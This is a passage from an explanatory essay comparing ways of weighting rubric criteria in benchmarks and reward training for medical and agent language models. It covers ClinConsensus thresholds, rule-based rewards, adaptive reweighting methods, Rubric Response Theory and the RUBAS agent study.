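ClinConsensus, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, does without individual weights. Each case has 30 criteria that count equally, and Zheng and colleagues give an answer no credit until it meets 10 of them:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if the answer meets fewer than 10

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 15 scores 28.6%. This threshold is meant to stop models from accumulating credit for scattered facts and generic advice. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% with the threshold.

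The minimum of 10 criteria comes from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases and other physicians graded. These answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. Doctors tend to write briefly, so those answers may have been short rather than inadequate.

The models were also held to a stricter standard than the physicians, because physicians graded the answers that set the threshold and GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, graded the models' answers. On a shared set of answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. That is about 7 criteria for every 10 the physicians marked as met.

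None of this changed which model came first. The ranking of the 11 models was nearly the same with thresholds from 6 to 16 and with no threshold. Ranking the models by the plain percentage of criteria met gave the same order as the threshold of 10. In this benchmark, the threshold mainly affects the models' absolute scores.

A threshold on the number of criteria also doesn't specify which ones an answer must meet, so in principle an answer that meets ten minor criteria could pass while one that meets nine essential criteria fails. Zheng and colleagues found that, where it was possible to pass on generic criteria alone, only about 1% of passing answers did so. They acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect the severity of different errors, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

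The ibuprofen rubric shows how much the kind of threshold matters. Every row of the table except the last uses the first author's weights. The last row counts the six criteria equally, rewords the fault as something to avoid, and applies the ClinConsensus formula with a minimum of five.

| Scoring rule | Long, safe answer | Short, safe answer | Complete answer that tells the user to stop the drug |
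|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Zero for the fault | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Zero for the fault or for omitting warning signs | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for the fault or for a long answer | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| At least five of six criteria | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Giving no credit to an answer with the fault solves the worst problem with the additive score, and both authors would presumably accept it, but it doesn't settle whether warning signs matter more than brevity. If each author also made a favorite criterion compulsory, they would disagree even more, because the answer one preferred would score zero with the other. The minimum score of five is worse still, since the dangerous answer passes and the short, safe one fails. Anyone who uses a threshold still has to decide which failures no other merit can make up for, which is as much a value judgment as choosing points.

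Thresholds also increase the effect of the judge model's mistakes. In the physicians' check of Med Evidence Bench, 297 of the verdicts concerned safety-critical errors. The published figures imply that the judge model and the physicians' majority both found an error in 14 cases, and that only one of them did in six others. Each of those six disagreements could decide whether an answer scored anything under the benchmark's rule, whereas it would move an additive score by a few points.

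In training, a threshold can also remove the incentive to improve a weak answer. About 9% of the models' answers to ClinConsensus met eight or nine criteria and scored zero, the same as an answer that met none. If every sampled answer to a prompt fell below the threshold, the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

Developers can also infer weights from judgments about whole answers. They collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and search for the weights that most often give the preferred answer the higher score. For example, if most people on a panel choose the short ibuprofen answer over the long one, the fitted weight for brevity must exceed the combined weight of warning signs and mechanism. To estimate those two weights separately, developers would need other pairs, in which an answer has one without the other.

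OpenAI used this approach for safety training in 2024. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues had a language model estimate whether each answer matched short descriptions, such as whether a refusal contained a brief apology or criticized the user. They added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, which predicts human preferences. They fitted the weights so that better answers outscored worse ones. The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of how well it avoided unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

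Most of the comparisons in that project came from rules OpenAI's researchers wrote, specifying which features an ideal refusal should have and which were unacceptable. The researchers used these rules to rank machine-written answers, so the fitted weights reproduced the company's policy. That is appropriate when a company wants a model to follow its policy, but it is not independent evidence that the policy has the right priorities.

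A medical project would have to choose whom to ask, and that choice could determine the result. Suppose that 70% of doctors prefer the long ibuprofen answer and 70% of patients prefer the short one. A panel with equal numbers of each would split evenly, and the fitted weight for brevity would equal the combined weight of warning signs and mechanism. With four doctors for every patient, 62% of the panel would prefer the long answer, and brevity would weigh less than the other two combined. Testing the weights on further choices by the same panel would show whether they predict that panel's opinions, but not whether the panel had the right mix of doctors and patients.

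The method also works much better when many questions share the same criteria, as OpenAI's did. Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per variable implies at least 165 comparisons for a rubric with 11 criteria. Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, so fitting all 5,000 rubrics separately would take at least 825,000 comparisons. Fitting the 34 consensus criteria is more practical, since the same estimate implies 510 to 680 comparisons in total. The real number would be higher because each criterion applies to only some conversations, but a project that already employs hundreds of physicians could collect that many.

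### Rescaling weights by how much answers differ

Some methods change the weights during training, usually to help the model learn faster. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi et al., 2026) introduces POW3R, which starts from human weights. According to Yazdani and colleagues, it rescales each criterion's weight by how much the model's sampled answers to a prompt differ on it, because the model learns nothing from a criterion that all the answers meet or all fail.

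This kind of rescaling can narrow the gap between an expert's weights. Suppose each weight is multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of sampled answers that meet the criterion. The multiplier is 1 when half the answers meet the criterion and 0 when all or none do. If a doctor gives 10 points for emergency advice and 4 for a useful detail, and seven of eight sampled answers contain the advice while four contain the detail, the weights become 4.4 and 4.0. The emergency advice is then worth 1.1 times as much as the detail instead of 2.5 times.

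The doctor may have chosen 10 points because leaving out emergency advice is rare and dangerous. If the model began to omit the advice more often, the multiplier would rise and restore some of the weight. Until then, the one answer without the advice would lose only slightly more points than an answer without the detail.

### Shifting weight towards unmet criteria

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, increase the weight of criteria that the model often fails, but set limits on the changes. They sort criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and each class has a base weight. At the end of each stage of training, the program measures how often the model fails each group of criteria and updates an adjustment, τ, which starts at zero:

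new τ = old τ + step size × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

weight = base weight × e^τ

The table shows this for the ibuprofen rubric, with invented base weights and failure rates and a step size of 1. The last column is calculated with unchanged failure rates and without the limits.

| Criterion | Class | Base weight | Failure rate | After one update | After two updates, without limits |
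|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is short and plain | Nice-to-have | 1 | 80% | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| Lists warning signs | Should-have | 2 | 50% | 2.21 | 2.44 |
| Names the risk | Must-have | 4 | 10% | 2.96 | 2.20 |
| Tells the user to stop the drug | Contraindication | 8 | 20% | 6.55 | 5.36 |

After two updates, brevity would outweigh naming the risk, only because the model was worse at being brief. Fan and Yoon prevent this by keeping the classes in order, so a should-have can't outweigh a must-have in a comparable group. They also cap each adjustment at the smallest gap between neighbouring classes, so no weight in this example can more than double or halve.

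These limits only partly preserve the order of the expert's priorities, and they don't preserve the ratios between weights. Naming the risk starts at four times the weight of brevity, but the two could end up almost equal without breaking either rule. The program groups criteria by whether they change when one fact in the prompt changes, and it enforces the order only within each group. With the base weights above, a should-have in one group could rise to 4 while a must-have in another fell to 2.

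MetaRubric did better than ordinary training with fixed weights on all four medical benchmarks and all three model families tested. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest conversations, a small Qwen model scored 13.02 instead of 10.56. That score leaves out the criteria for communication and completeness, so it doesn't measure how the changing weights affected the balance between them.

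It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the weights, because MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria, checks that an answer contains the content it gets credit for, and adds a separate reward for answers from which a second model can recover the important facts. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights, the HealthBench score fell by 3.17 points to 9.85, slightly below ordinary training. Freezing only the wording lowered the HealthBench score more than freezing only the weights, but the reverse was true on a benchmark of dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

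A new model trained on MetaRubric's final rubric, with no further changes to the rubric, scored 9.04 on HealthBench, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training on the original rubric. The final weights suited a model that had already been through the earlier stages, but they were no better than the original weights as general priorities. A benchmark designer therefore shouldn't treat such weights as a corrected version of the specialists' own.

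### Replacing points with an estimate of quality

Yazdani and colleagues go further with Rubric Response Theory, which doesn't use the points in the reward at all. It adapts a method from educational testing that treats each criterion like an exam question. A criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

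Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z = b. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The program then finds the value of z that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. That value is the reward.

Two answers with the same point total can get different rewards, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of poor quality than failing a hard one. The model's equations imply that a criterion met by 98% of answers of a given quality should count about one and a half times as much as an equally discriminating one met by half of them. POW3R does roughly the opposite, favouring criteria on which the sampled answers differ.

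The extra weight on rare failures doesn't depend on how much harm they do, though a doctor might welcome it. The ibuprofen answer that tells the user to stop a prescribed drug also meets all five merits. Five verdicts suggest a good answer and one suggests a bad one, so the estimated quality could remain high unless the network had learned that this fault strongly indicates a poor answer. Discrimination measures how well a criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric, and a criterion that detects a fatal mistake disagrees with the rest when the answer is otherwise excellent.

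The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, which is doubtful when good qualities compete. Long answers are more likely than short ones to list warning signs, so a single measure of quality can't represent both of the ibuprofen authors' priorities. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria share one target, and suggest that future versions could use several measures of quality where trade-offs are explicit.

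To compare the methods, they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on four sets of rubrics. The table shows the average percentages of criteria met and available points earned.

| Reward used in training | Criteria met | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Weighted sum of points | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 75.1% | 75.5% |

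The model trained without the points earned more points than the model trained to maximize them. In this experiment, ignoring the points during training didn't make the model worse, on average, on the priorities they represent. But the differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. With two other models, the new method did about as well as the ordinary sum. Gains on other criteria could also offset losses on a few important ones, which the average wouldn't show.

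Across the three models, the typical length of its answers was also 10.6% to 47.9% lower than after training on the weighted sum, although nobody had raised the weight on brevity. Yazdani and colleagues don't establish why.

A program can use the same statistics to choose which criteria the judge checks, which reduces the cost of training. With half of the criteria unchecked, scores stayed within 0.1 points of those from training with every criterion checked. But the program tends to leave out criteria that nearly all answers are expected to meet, because checking them provides little information. A criterion that 98% of answers are expected to meet provides about a fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one that half are expected to meet. If the unchecked criterion is the instruction to call an ambulance, the model could occasionally omit that instruction without any effect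 on the reward. A developer could prevent this by always checking the criteria that specialists consider critical.

### Fixed and generated weights

If priorities depend on the task, a language model could choose new weights for each task. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which act by calling software tools. Its rubrics cover four dimensions: whether the agent uses tools safely, gives them safe and correct inputs, produces a safe final response, and is helpful. The researchers compared fixed weights with weights that a language model set for each task.

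The two versions performed similarly. Across three models, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher and changed the agents' tool-use scores by between −1.0 and +0.8 points. Loye and colleagues chose fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. They are also easier to criticize, because a reader has only four numbers to assess instead of a different set for each of 2,353 training tasks.

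The two sets of weights may have been similar, so the result doesn't show that weights are unimportant. Larger changes had clear effects. When Loye and colleagues removed the dimension for safe responses, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, one model's safety score fell by 12.0 points. The choice of training tasks also acted as a kind of weight, since 85% involved harmful requests and only 5% involved ordinary ones.

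It also doesn't show that either set matched specialists' priorities. A language model wrote the criteria, and Loye and colleagues chose the fixed weights partly from their test results. Test results alone aren't enough to choose weights. In one test, removing the dimension for safe and correct inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much usefulness someone is willing to give up for safety.
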